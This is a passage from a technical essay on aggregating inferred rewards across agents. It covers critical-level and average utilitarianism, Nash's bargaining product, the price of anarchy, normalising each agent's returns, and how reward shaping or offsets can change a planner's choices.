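The critical level $\alpha$ is the return at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people.

| | Without Cal | With Cal | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10 | 10.5 | Create Cal |
| Total above a critical level of 1 | 8 | 7.5 | Don't |
| Average | 5 | 3.5 | Don't |

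A critical level of 1 lowers the sum by 2 without Cal and by 3 with him. Only the deduction for Cal affects the comparison, so a planner who accidentally sets Cal's return 1 too low makes the same choice as one who believes in a critical level of 1. Before any deduction, the sum is 0.5 higher with Cal, so any critical level above 0.5 reverses the choice.

Adding the same constant $k$ to everyone's return doesn't change the choice of a planner who maximizes the average, because the averages become $5+k$ without Cal and $3.5+k$ with him. Under total utilitarianism, the sums become $10+2k$ and $10.5+3k$, so the choice flips when $k$ is below −0.5. Adding a constant to only one agent's return can change the choice under the average too. If we add more than 4.5 to Cal's return, the average with him rises above 5, so the planner creates him. Ann's constant also matters under the average, unlike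 under the total, although she always exists. Subtracting 10 from her return leaves an average of 0 without Cal and about 0.17 with him, because her loss is spread over more people when he exists.

If a rule's choices are to stay the same when everyone's return rises by $k$, its critical level must also rise by $k$. Averaging meets this condition because its critical level is the current average, the level at which adding someone leaves the average unchanged, while a fixed critical level fails it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, report that requiring rankings to stay the same under any common constant and common positive factor leads, together with some other conditions, to average utilitarianism.

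Although this seems to give a planner who distrusts the zero a reason to use the average, averaging can make a choice depend on the lifetime utility of someone it cannot affect. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which a parent can either devote resources to a disabled child or have a second child and spend them on that one. With one child, the parent has a lifetime utility of 6 and the child 5. With two, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's lifetime utility was 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so the parent should have only one. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so the parent should have the second child. Critical-level utilitarianism favours one child whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, regardless of Euclid's utility.

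The average can also favour creating bad lives. If two people have utilities of 6 and −14, the average is −4, so adding a third person at −2 raises it. A planner who averages only over people currently alive can also raise the average by painlessly killing anyone below it. Counting lifetime returns, including those of people who have died, prevents this last result but not the others.

Blackorby and colleagues regard independence from people like Euclid as important. They show that, given some basic conditions, only critical-level principles make the ranking independent of both the utilities and the existence of unaffected people. Some of these principles give extra weight to the worse off. Under any critical-level principle, changing the common zero can change the ranking. In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (1999), the three economists conclude that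 choices with a variable population require more information about utilities than choices with a fixed one. They propose supplying this information through norms, such as the convention that a neutral life has utility zero for everyone.

### How low can the zero be?

Raising everyone's return by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the critical level. If a planner's inferred returns are all too high by 1, a person whose true return is −0.5 appears to add 0.5 to the total. The planner would then create people whose lives are not worth living, as long as each new person reduced the others' total return by less than 0.5.

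Many philosophers think that even zero is too low. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that under total utilitarianism, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population, no matter how good the lives in the smaller one are. He called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people with excellent lives, at 80 each, have a total of 800 billion, while a hundred trillion people at 0.01 each have a total of one trillion.

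A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion. With $\alpha=1$, each life at 0.01 lowers the total by 0.99. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive level for this reason. But enough lives just above the critical level still outweigh any smaller population, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) warns that setting the level high enough to make this acceptable is "a double-edged sword". For example, with a critical level of 30, one person at −30 contributes −60, while four people at 10 contribute −80, so the principle prefers one life of suffering to four lives worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

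The main reply to Parfit is that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be right. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agree that an adequate theory need not avoid the conclusion, though they disagree about why. Some argue that our intuitions are unreliable here because we can't grasp numbers this large, are bad at adding up many small benefits, and may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. Parfit later wrote that we can't reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

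Some also argue that rival theories have similar implications once we include people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a thousand people lived in the past with welfare of −100 each, and we can add either 10 people at 80 or 10,000 at 0.1. The average would be about −98 in the first case and −9 in the second, so average utilitarianism favours adding the many barely good lives. This weakens the case for switching to the average, but it doesn't show that zero is the right critical level, which the statement leaves open.

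A planner could try to avoid choosing a single critical level by using a range, as in the principles Bossert, Cato and Kamaga discuss in *The structure of critical sets*. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the lower end favours creating Cal and the upper end opposes it, so neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) objects to this with a pair of lotteries. In the first, a coin decides whether Cal or Dee will exist. In the second, it decides whether both will exist or neither. Each has a 50% chance of the same life in both lotteries, so slightly improving that life in the first lottery should make that lottery better. But if adding one such life always gives an incomparable outcome, even after the improvement, then no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, and it is hard to see how the first lottery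 could be better overall.

The objection doesn't apply to a planner who thinks there is a definite zero but is unsure where it lies. That planner can use an expected value. If Cal's return is equally likely to be 1 or 0.4, its expected value is 0.7, which exceeds the 0.5 that Ann and Ben would lose.

### Learning agents that join and leave

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn together, the number of agents can change within an episode, as when a robot's battery runs out or a new character enters a video game. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams in which all agents share one reward. No agent in such a team has its own reward, or its own zero point, so creating an agent is worthwhile only if it increases the team's reward. A planner who applied this rule to Ann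 and Ben would compare 10 with 9.5 and leave Cal out, however good his life would be.

Cohen and colleagues try to solve what they call the posthumous credit assignment problem. An agent may do something that removes it from the episode but lets its teammates earn a reward later. If that reward is 1 and arrives 20 steps later, it is worth about 0.82 to the team at $\gamma=0.99$, but a learner that stops counting rewards when it is removed counts this one as 0.

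The usual remedy is to put a departed agent in an absorbing state, where it stays without influencing anything until the whole team has finished. This state resembles the terminal state of a single-agent task, but the team's later rewards still count towards the value of the departed agent's earlier actions. Programs typically represent this state by filling the agent's place in the input with zeros.

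Cohen and colleagues found that this filler slows learning. In a small test, a neural network had to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a fixed value in the empty places. The network took longer to learn when more places could be empty. If the filler was 0.4, it could never fully solve the task, because 0.4 might also be a real number in the list. A network with an attention mechanism, which accepts lists of any length and so needs no filler, learned faster.

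They built this mechanism into a training method called MA-POCA and compared it with an existing method that used absorbing states. In one game, an agent had to sacrifice itself to kill a dragon so that a teammate could pick up the key to the exit. In another, agents had to create new teammates to continue the task. MA-POCA learned much faster in both, although the older method eventually found the best policy too. Agents trained with a third method, which gave them no credit for rewards after their removal, gradually learned to avoid the dragon. They escaped the dungeon only about half the time, when one of them ran into the dragon by accident. On two tasks with a fixed team, MA-POCA was only slightly faster than the older method, which suggests that its advantage came mainly from how it handled missing agents.

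Researchers still treat teams whose membership changes as a separate case. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) is devoted to such teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which is about teams of language models, includes a guide to choosing a credit assignment method. One of the guide's four questions is whether the set of agents can change while the system runs.

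Filling empty places is riskier when each agent has its own return. If a program records a return of 0 for Cal in futures where he doesn't exist, the sums are still 10 without him and 10.5 with him, and the choice is right only if his return of 1 is measured from the correct zero. If the program then averages over all three places, it compares $10/3\approx3.33$ with $10.5/3=3.5$ and creates Cal. The averages over agents who exist are 5 and 3.5, so a planner who meant to use average utilitarianism would have applied total utilitarianism instead.

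## Disagreement points and ratios of welfare

A planner may need to know each person's zero even when everyone is certain to exist, because people can refuse a plan. Suppose Ann and Ben must both agree to a route. If either refuses, both stay at home and get a return of 0. Agent $i$'s disagreement point, $d_i$, is the return that agent gets if there is no agreement.

A planner can maximise the welfare sum over only those policies that give every agent $i$ at least its disagreement point $d_i$, a limit that economists call a participation constraint. The planner can instead maximise the product of the agents' gains over their disagreement points. Reporting a policy's welfare as a percentage of the best policy's also requires a zero point. Comparing policies by the plain sum uses only the differences between their returns, but these calculations use the level of a return, so constants that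 cancel in the plain comparison can affect the result.

### When people can refuse

When both disagreement points are 0, the left-hand route gives Ben 0, which is just enough for him to accept it, and the planner goes left for a sum of 4. Suppose a hidden potential with $\Phi(s_0)=1$ lowers his inferred returns to −1 on the left and 1 on the right. If the planner still compares these returns with 0, it will look as if Ben would refuse the left-hand route. The planner therefore goes right, which lowers the true sum to 3, or tosses a coin between the routes if that is allowed, which lowers the expected true sum to 3.5.

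The opposite error leads to plans that Ben would refuse. Suppose he could earn 1 by staying at home, so he would accept the right-hand route but not the left. If a potential raises his inferred returns to 2 and 4 while the planner keeps $d_{\text{Ben}}$ at 1, the planner proposes going left. Ben refuses, and the two get a total of 1 at home instead of 3 on the right.

Both errors disappear if the planner uses the same inferred reward to evaluate staying at home. Ben's disagreement point is then −1 in the first example and 3 in the second, and the planner again infers correctly whether he would accept each route.

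Ben's refusals can also provide the evidence that was missing for Cal, who never had a choice about whether to exist. In the Boltzmann choice model with a known $\beta$, we can infer Ben's gain over staying at home from how often he accepts a route, but we can't infer the level of either return.

### Nash's product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled and fully informed people should expect to get from a chance to cooperate. Preferences between lotteries leave a scale and a constant open in each person's utility, and Nash removed the constant by giving the outcome without cooperation a utility of zero. With the disagreement point written out, his solution is the available outcome that maximises

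$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i),$$

provided that both people can gain.

He derived this from three conditions. No available outcome may be better for both people than the solution. If the situation is symmetrical, both people must gain equally. And removing options other than the solution must not change the solution.

To see why these conditions lead to a product, we can choose units so that the outcome with the largest product becomes $(1,1)$. No available outcome can then have a sum above 2, because some lottery between it and $(1,1)$ would have a product above 1, the maximum. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side along the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If every point in the square were available, the conditions on symmetry and mutual benefit would select $(1,1)$. Removing the points that are not available leaves that choice unchanged.

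In Nash's example, Bill and Jack exchange goods without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. From the utilities Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so letting Bill keep it would change their gains to 14 and 4. This would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56. Nash described the utility functions as arbitrary, so his solution gives no weight to Bill's number for the ball being higher than Jack's.

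The product also disagrees with the sum about Ann and Ben.

| Product of gains | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards, both $d_i=0$ | $4\times0=0$ | $1\times2=2$ |
| Ben's reward doubled | $4\times0=0$ | $1\times4=4$ |
| Ben's returns raised by 3, $d_{\text{Ben}}$ still 0 | $4\times3=12$ | $1\times5=5$ |
| Ben's returns raised by 3, $d_{\text{Ben}}$ recomputed as 3 | $4\times0=0$ | $1\times2=2$ |

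With the original rewards, the right-hand route is chosen. Doubling Ben's reward doubles both products, so the choice stays the same. If the routes were compared by a plain sum, multiplying one agent's reward by a large enough factor could reverse the choice.

Nash assumed that people can agree to lotteries. If the planner goes left with probability $p$, the product of their gains is $(1+3p)\times2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/3$. Ann then gains 2 and Ben gains 4/3. Nash's proof rescales rewards so that each person's gain at the solution is 1, which gives Ann's reward a weight of 1/2 and Ben's a weight of 3/4. Ben's reward therefore counts 1.5 times as much as Ann's, and at that ratio the weighted sums for left and right tie.

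So Nash's method does set an exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's, but it calculates this rate from the available outcomes and the disagreement point rather than from evidence about how much each of them cares.

### Evaluating no agreement with the same reward

The last two rows of the table use a potential with $\Phi(s_0)=-3$, which raises Ben's return by 3 on both routes. If the planner leaves $d_{\text{Ben}}$ at 0, the left-hand route wins by 12 to 5, and allowing lotteries doesn't change that. But staying at home is also a trajectory from $s_0$ to a terminal state, so shaping adds $0-(-3)=3$ to its return. Once the planner recomputes $d_{\text{Ben}}$, Ben's gains are 0 and 2 again, and the right-hand route wins.

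In general, we can treat the absence of agreement as one more joint policy, $\pi_0$, with $d_i=J_i(\pi_0)$. If a change to agent $i$'s reward has return shift $D_i$, the new gain is

$$J_i'(\pi)-J_i'(\pi_0)=J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_0)+D_i(\pi)-D_i(\pi_0).$$

The cancellation in the shaping theorem makes $D_i(\pi)$ and $D_i(\pi_0)$ equal when both policies start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Shaping then changes neither the participation constraint nor the product. A disagreement point taken from a survey or an earlier fit of Ben's reward doesn't contain the same potential, so shaping can change both.

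Using the same reward is not enough if the starting states differ. Suppose the planner evaluates Ben's life at home from another state $z$, where $\Phi(z)=1$ and the true return is 0. Shaping changes $d_{\text{Ben}}$ to −1 and his returns on the two routes to 3 and 5. His gains become 4 and 6 instead of 0 and 2, so left wins by 16 to 6. The error in each gain is $\Phi(z)-\Phi(s_0)$, which is 4 here.

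A per-step offset $c$ changes the gain by $c[L_i(\pi)-L_i(\pi_0)]$, where $L_i$ is again the agent's expected discounted number of steps. The offset therefore cancels only if the planner evaluates the disagreement outcome with the same reward and starting state, and $L_i$ is the same with and without agreement. Suppose $c=1$, both routes take two steps and staying at home ends the episode after one. The offset adds 2 to Ben's return on either route but only 1 to his disagreement point, so his gains become 1 and 3. Left then wins by 4 to 3, even though the planner recomputed $d_{\text{Ben}}$. When there is discounting, the terminal reward described earlier removes this error because it accounts for all the steps after an ending.

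The product is independent of the scale of an agent's rewards only if the disagreement point is rescaled with them. If staying at home gave Ben a reward of −1, his gains would be 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and left would win by 4 to 3. Doubling his rewards for left and right but leaving $d_{\text{Ben}}$ at −1 gives gains of 1 and 5, so right wins by 5 to 4. Doubling $d_{\text{Ben}}$ as well restores the original choice.

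### Percentages of the best total

With the original rewards, the right-hand route achieves 75% of the highest welfare sum. If shaping lowers Ben's returns by 3, the sums become 0 on the right and 1 on the left, so the ratio falls to 0 although the ranking is unchanged. If shaping lowers his returns by 5, the sums become −2 and −1, so the worse route appears to achieve 200% of the highest sum.

The planner can avoid this by subtracting the sum without agreement from both totals:

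$$\frac{W(\pi)-W(\pi_0)}{\max_{\pi'}W(\pi')-W(\pi_0)}.$$

When everyone's return at home is 0, the ratio is still 3/4. When shaping lowers all of Ben's returns by 3, including his return at home, the ratio is $(0+3)/(1+3)$, which is again 3/4.

Engineers and computer scientists often use the price of anarchy to measure how much is lost when people pursue their own interests. When the aim is to minimize total cost, this ratio is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal.

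*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every driver must take the same access road before choosing between two routes. Suppose the routes take an average of 4 minutes at equilibrium and 3 minutes at best, for a ratio of 1.33. Including a 30-minute access road reduces the ratio to $34/33$, about 1.03. The drivers' choices still waste an average of one minute per driver, but the system now looks almost perfectly efficient.

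Adding a constant to one user's private cost need not affect the ratio if the planner measures the system's cost separately. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) does this for tolls, which change the costs users act on but not the total congestion cost by which the planner judges the outcome. A constant added to one user's private cost under every outcome then changes neither the equilibria nor the system's cost. If the planner instead calculates the system's cost by adding up inferred rewards, the constant becomes part of that cost and can change the ratio.

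For cases where the planner adds up individual costs, Shilov, He and their co-authors propose measuring savings relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which a traveller would give up the trip. If the reservation cost is 10 minutes for the choice between the two routes, the savings are 7 minutes at the optimum and 6 at equilibrium, a ratio of 1.17. Including the access road adds 30 minutes to both the trip and the reservation cost, so the savings don't change.

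The ratio for the sum still depends on the reservation cost, however. Raising that cost from 10 minutes to 100 would give $97/96$, or about 1.01. The researchers assume a large reservation cost in their traffic model because the travellers have no convenient alternative. This keeps all the savings positive, but it also pushes the ratio towards 1.

Including a reservation cost also gives a planner more ways to combine people's welfare. The theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers yielded the sum because it assumed that people's units were comparable but their zeros were not. Here each person's zero is the point at which they stop travelling, so the planner can compare how far people are above it. With comparable units, the planner can use the sum of savings, their product or the smallest saving, depending on how much inequality matters.

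The choice can reverse a comparison of tolls. In an example with two travellers, Shilov and colleagues calculated these ratios, with savings in the numerator at the optimum and in the denominator at equilibrium:

| Toll | Sum | Nash product | Smallest saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.055 | 1.134 | 1.143 |
| 4 | 1.086 | 1.057 | 1.143 |

The ratio is better with no toll under the sum, better with a toll of 4 under the Nash product, and the same for both tolls under the smallest saving. In a simplified model of Zurich with 14,178 trips, raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre improved efficiency substantially under the sum, but not under the other rules. Travellers' costs in these calculations include the toll, so each toll has its own optimum, and a ratio closer to 1 doesn't show that travellers are better off under that toll.

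### Which changes of scale move the ratio?

In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) measure each player's payoff relative to a baseline, which cancels any constant added to both. Multiplying everyone's gains over the baseline by the same factor leaves the ratio of welfare sums unchanged, but multiplying only one player's gains can change it. In their example, multiplying one player's payoff by 3 changes the ratio from $6/4 = 1.5$ to $13/8 = 1.625$.

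A prisoner's dilemma with familiar payoffs reproduces these figures. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The equilibrium total is 4, and the highest total is 6, from mutual cooperation. Tripling one player's payoffs raises the equilibrium total to $6+2=8$ and the highest total to $12+1=13$, which now comes from that player defecting alone. The change of scale therefore changes which outcome is optimal as well as the ratio.

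The ratio of Nash products stays at 9/4 because tripling one player's gain triples both the numerator and the denominator. This invariance depends on which outcome is assigned a payoff of zero. The researchers assign zero to a baseline outcome, such as receiving no resources, and assume that every player strictly prefers every other outcome to it. If we add 1 to one player's other payoffs but leave the baseline at 0, the product becomes $4\times3=12$ for cooperation and $3\times2=6$ at equilibrium, and the ratio falls from 9/4 to 2.

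With the original rewards, the left-hand route violates their assumption because it gives Ben no more than staying at home. If that route were an equilibrium, computing the Nash ratio would require dividing by zero.

Where the assumption holds, they can prove limits on inefficiency that don't depend on anyone's units. In one class of games, each player chooses a single resource whose value falls no faster than $1/x^p$ as its load $x$ grows. They prove that a weighted geometric mean of the players' gains at any equilibrium is at least $1/2^p$ of the best achievable. With $p=1$, every equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the best possible welfare by this measure. They compare each player's gain only with that player's own gain after switching resources, so individual scale factors cancel.

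### When an algorithm reintroduces scale

A rule can be independent of scale while a program that approximates it is not. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, studies how to assign scarce objects to agents who report how much they value each feature. The disagreement point is an agent's average utility under a uniformly random assignment. If we multiply agent $i$'s utilities by $c_i>0$, this average is multiplied by $c_i$ too, so

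$$c_iu_i-c_id_i=c_i(u_i-d_i).$$

Every product of gains changes by the same positive factor, so the best assignment stays the same. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities leaves the gains unchanged, because Aldridge computes the average from those same utilities.

Finding the assignment with the highest product is generally slow, so the paper's algorithm reduces each agent's report and each object's features to a single score, sorts both lists and matches them in order. Without a correction, the length of a report affects its score. In one market with two agents, doubling the second agent's report from $(2\varepsilon,3)$ to $(4\varepsilon,6)$ changes the assignment and lowers the product from $\varepsilon^2$ to 0, although both reports express the same relative preferences. Aldridge fixes this by dividing each report by its length before calculating the score.

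This fix doesn't stop agents from lying about their relative preferences. In a separate example, an agent gets an object worth 6.378 instead of one worth 6.041 by misreporting how much it values one feature compared with the other. The corrected algorithm cannot detect this, because the lie changes the direction of the report and not just its length.

The product also does not distinguish between assignments when the agents agree strongly enough about which objects are best. Every assignment then leaves at least one agent worse off than under random assignment, and Aldridge counts the product as zero whenever that happens. In an example with three agents and three objects, all six possible assignments score zero.

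To compare such assignments in experiments, Aldridge replaces any gain below 0.01 with 0.01. But this floor makes the choice depend on the scale of rewards again. With the floor, the product of Ann's and Ben's gains is $4\times0.01=0.04$ on the left and 2 on the right. Dividing Ben's reward by 100 lowers the right-hand product to 0.02 but leaves the left-hand one at 0.04, so the choice reverses.

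### Sum or product in cooperative AI?

When several AI systems make decisions together, each may use a different rule. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) considered companies that train systems separately and then let them negotiate. In one of the paper's games, two systems each choose B or S. If both choose B, one receives 4 and the other receives 1. If both choose S, each receives 2, and if their choices differ, each receives 0.

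B has the higher sum, 5 against 4 for S, but the smaller of the two returns is larger under S. The Nash product is 4 for either outcome, but choosing between them with a coin toss that both systems can see gives expected returns of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. If one system chooses B for the higher total and the other chooses S for equality, both get nothing, even though each followed a rule that treats the two sides impartially. The researchers called this kind of conflict normative disagreement.

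In the experiments, separately trained systems usually cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, but did much worse in bargaining games when they had learned different welfare rules. Systems that could switch between rules reached agreement more often if they had a rule in common. But a flexible system paired with an inflexible one followed its partner's preferred rule.

A difference in reward scale can cause the same failure even when both systems maximise the sum. Suppose one system has inferred the second player's reward correctly, while the other has inferred a reward three times as large. The first system chooses B, where its sum is 5, over S, where it is 4. The second chooses S, where its sum is 8, over B, where it is 7. With the Nash product, both would choose the coin toss, as long as each measures gains from its own estimate of the return without agreement. This is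 a good reason to use the product when separately trained systems have no shared unit of reward.

The systems would still have to agree on the product as their rule and on what happens if they don't reach an agreement. Suppose the first player could now get 1 on its own. If both choose B with probability $p$ and both choose S otherwise, the product is $(1+2p)(2-p)$, which is highest at $p=3/4$. The first player's expected return rises from 3 to 3.5, and the second's falls from 1.5 to 1.25. A player can therefore benefit from exaggerating its outside option. Even if the option is real, it seems a poor reason for an impartial planner to give that player more, although actual bargainers may well do so.

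The product also conflicts with a premise of Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Under that theory, a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. B and S have the same Nash product, but the coin toss between them has a higher one. People who value a fair chance may welcome this result, but they have to give up Harsanyi's premise.

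It also makes planning harder. The planner can no longer combine everyone's rewards into one reward function and maximise its expected return, because the product of expected gains can differ from the expected product (4.5 and 4 for the coin toss). Shilov, Nax and Bolognani choose the product of expected gains for the same kind of lottery, since each player also evaluates lotteries by expected gain.

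For Ann and Ben, the choice between sum and product can disappear if failing to agree is bad enough. Suppose it would give each of them a return of $-t$. Without lotteries, the products are $(4+t)t$ on the left and $(1+t)(2+t)$ on the right, so left wins once $t$ exceeds 2. As $t$ grows, the product ranks policies more and more as the sum does, because

$$\log(u_i+t)\approx\log t+\frac{u_i}{t}.$$

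But a planner who says that failure would cost Ann and Ben the same amount $t$ has already compared their units.

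## Normalising each agent's reward before adding

A planner with no evidence about how Ann's units compare with Ben's can rescale everyone's returns to a standard size and then add them. Range normalisation sets each agent's worst available return, $\min J_i$, to 0 and the best, $\max J_i$, to 1:

$$\hat J_i(\pi)=\frac{J_i(\pi)-\min J_i}{\max J_i-\min J_i}.$$

Doubling Ben's reward doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so it no longer affects the choice. (If an agent is indifferent between all policies, the denominator is zero, and the planner can leave that agent out.)

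Economists call the sum of these rescaled returns relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive it in *Relative Utilitarianism* from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for social choice. The main condition they weaken is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. They let the ranking also depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Others start from Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, add three axioms about how a planner trades one person's chance of their favourite outcome against another's. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality requirement for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

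If left and right are the only routes, Ann's returns become 1 and 0, Ben's become 0 and 1, and the routes tie. With only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gets a stake of 1, so the sum is a majority vote. In the earlier example of a mild majority and a strongly opposed minority, the majority's option would win after range normalisation, which is the wrong choice if the original numbers measured how much people cared.

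### Options that nobody would choose

With more than two options, each person's normalised stake in the choice between left and right also depends on the other options. Suppose the planner could also send Ann and Ben through a swamp, which Ann hates, or by ferry, which makes Ben seasick.

| | Left | Right | Swamp | Ferry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's return | 4 | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| Ben's return | 0 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

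The swamp and the ferry have the lowest totals, both before and after normalising. Even so, listing them changes the normalised sums for the other two routes:

| Options the planner lists | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left and right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left, right and swamp | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Left, right and ferry | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| All four | 1.71 | 1.67 |

Listing the swamp stretches Ann's range from 3 to 9, so her stake in going left shrinks from 1 to a third. Ben loses influence in the same way when the planner lists the ferry. If the planner lists all four options and Ben pretends not to mind the ferry, his range shrinks back to 2 and the planner goes right. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalisation that always picks a Pareto-optimal option depends on irrelevant alternatives and can be manipulated by lying, unless it makes one party a dictator.

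There is a case for letting the other options count. Dhillon and Mertens open by quoting the argument that we can tell whether one person's preference is stronger than another's only by looking at how both people compare the two options with further ones. We can make such a comparison using the swamp. Ann is indifferent between the right-hand route and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of left and a one-third chance of the swamp, so the step from right to left is a third of the distance from the swamp to left. For Ben, the step between the two routes is two-sevenths of the distance from the ferry to the right-hand route. But preferences over lotteries give us only these fractions. Treating Ann's whole range as equal to Ben's is a further assumption, which one might defend as fair even if it doesn't accurately describe how much they care.

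### Equal variance and equal say

Variance normalisation uses all the listed options and not just the two extremes. It subtracts an agent's mean return over the options, $\mu_i$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_i$:

$$\tilde J_i(\pi)=\frac{J_i(\pi)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defends this method mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to treat the theories fairly. The mathematics is the same, with theories in place of people and the probability of each theory as its weight. The paper also mentions two other methods, which Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised to show that range normalisation is arbitrary. One equalises the distance from the worst option to the average, and the other equalises the distance from the average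 to the best.

To choose between methods, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to make precise, in two ways, the idea that everyone should have an equal say. The first supports normalising by variance, range or a measure based on distances from the median, depending on the other assumptions. The second supports variance or a measure based on the average difference between pairs of options. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that both ways support.

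Range and variance normalisation can differ a lot when there are many options. Suppose there are 100 options, and one person values a single option at 1 and the rest at 0, while another values half at 1 and half at 0. Range normalisation gives both a stake of 1. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so variance normalisation gives the first person a stake of about 10 and the second a stake of 2. The first person's larger stake in effect compensates them for being indifferent between most pairs of options.

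Variance normalisation also depends on how many times the planner lists an option. When Ann and Ben's four options are each listed once, Ann's stake in left over right is $3/3.27=0.92$ and Ben's stake in right over left is $2/2.59=0.77$, so the planner goes left. If the planner lists a second, identical track through the swamp, Ann's stake becomes 0.83 and Ben's becomes 0.86, so the planner goes right. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation because they don't change anyone's best or worst return.

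Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call a method narrow if it normalises afresh for every decision. They prove that narrow methods can choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. This can happen because a narrow method turns each choice between two options into a majority vote. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

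They prefer a broad method, which divides by the average range or variance over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by their prior probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally likely to face a choice of route, where Ann's stake is 3 and Ben's is 2, or a choice of music, where Ann's stake is 1 and Ben's is 4. Ann's average range is 2 and Ben's is 3. Dividing by these averages gives Ann a stake of 1.5 in the route against Ben's 0.67, and a stake of 0.5 in the music against his 1.33, so each gets their way on the decision they care about more. Under a narrow method, both decisions would be ties. The broad method does better, but the planner has to specify which decisions Ann and Ben might have faced and how likely each was.

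### Shaping returns when the planner measures step rewards

A planner may find it easier to look up the largest step reward than to calculate the range of returns, and so might divide each agent's rewards by the largest absolute value of any of that agent's step rewards. With the original rewards, the divisor is 4 for Ann and 2 for Ben. With the earlier potential in Ben's reward, his largest step reward in absolute value is −13, so the planner divides his rewards by 13 instead of 2.

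| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, divided by 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Ben unshaped, divided by 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Ben shaped, divided by 13 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Sum with Ben shaped | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The planner goes right without the potential and left with it. Shaping leaves Ben's stake at 2, but the planner now divides it by 13, which comes almost entirely from the potential. Other potentials would increase his influence. With $\Phi(s_0)=1$, $\Phi(x)=0.5$ and $\Phi(y)=1.5$, his step rewards are −0.5 and −0.5 on the left and 0.5 and 0.5 on the right. Dividing by 0.5 gives him a stake of 4. So the planner could give Ben any stake from almost 0 up to 4, depending on a potential that his behaviour doesn't reveal.

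Normalising the range of returns avoids this. Shaping lowers agent $i$'s return by the same amount, $k_i$, under every policy, including the agent's best and worst. Therefore

$$\frac{[J_i(\pi)-k_i]-[\min J_i-k_i]}{[\max J_i-k_i]-[\min J_i-k_i]}=\hat J_i(\pi).$$

Ben's shaped returns of −3 and −1 still become 0 and 1. Shaping doesn't change the standard deviation over policies either. To find the range, the planner has to solve two planning problems for each agent, one for the best policy and one for the worst. An offset can still change the result when episodes vary in length.

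Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, faced the question of what to measure when they adapted variance normalisation to sequential decisions. Each moral theory in their simulations had its own reward. They wrote $Q_i(s,a)$ for the return that theory $i$ expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the compromise policy. They calculated the variance of $Q_i(s,a)$ over the actions in each state, and averaged it over the states the policy visits:

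$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac1m\sum_a\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

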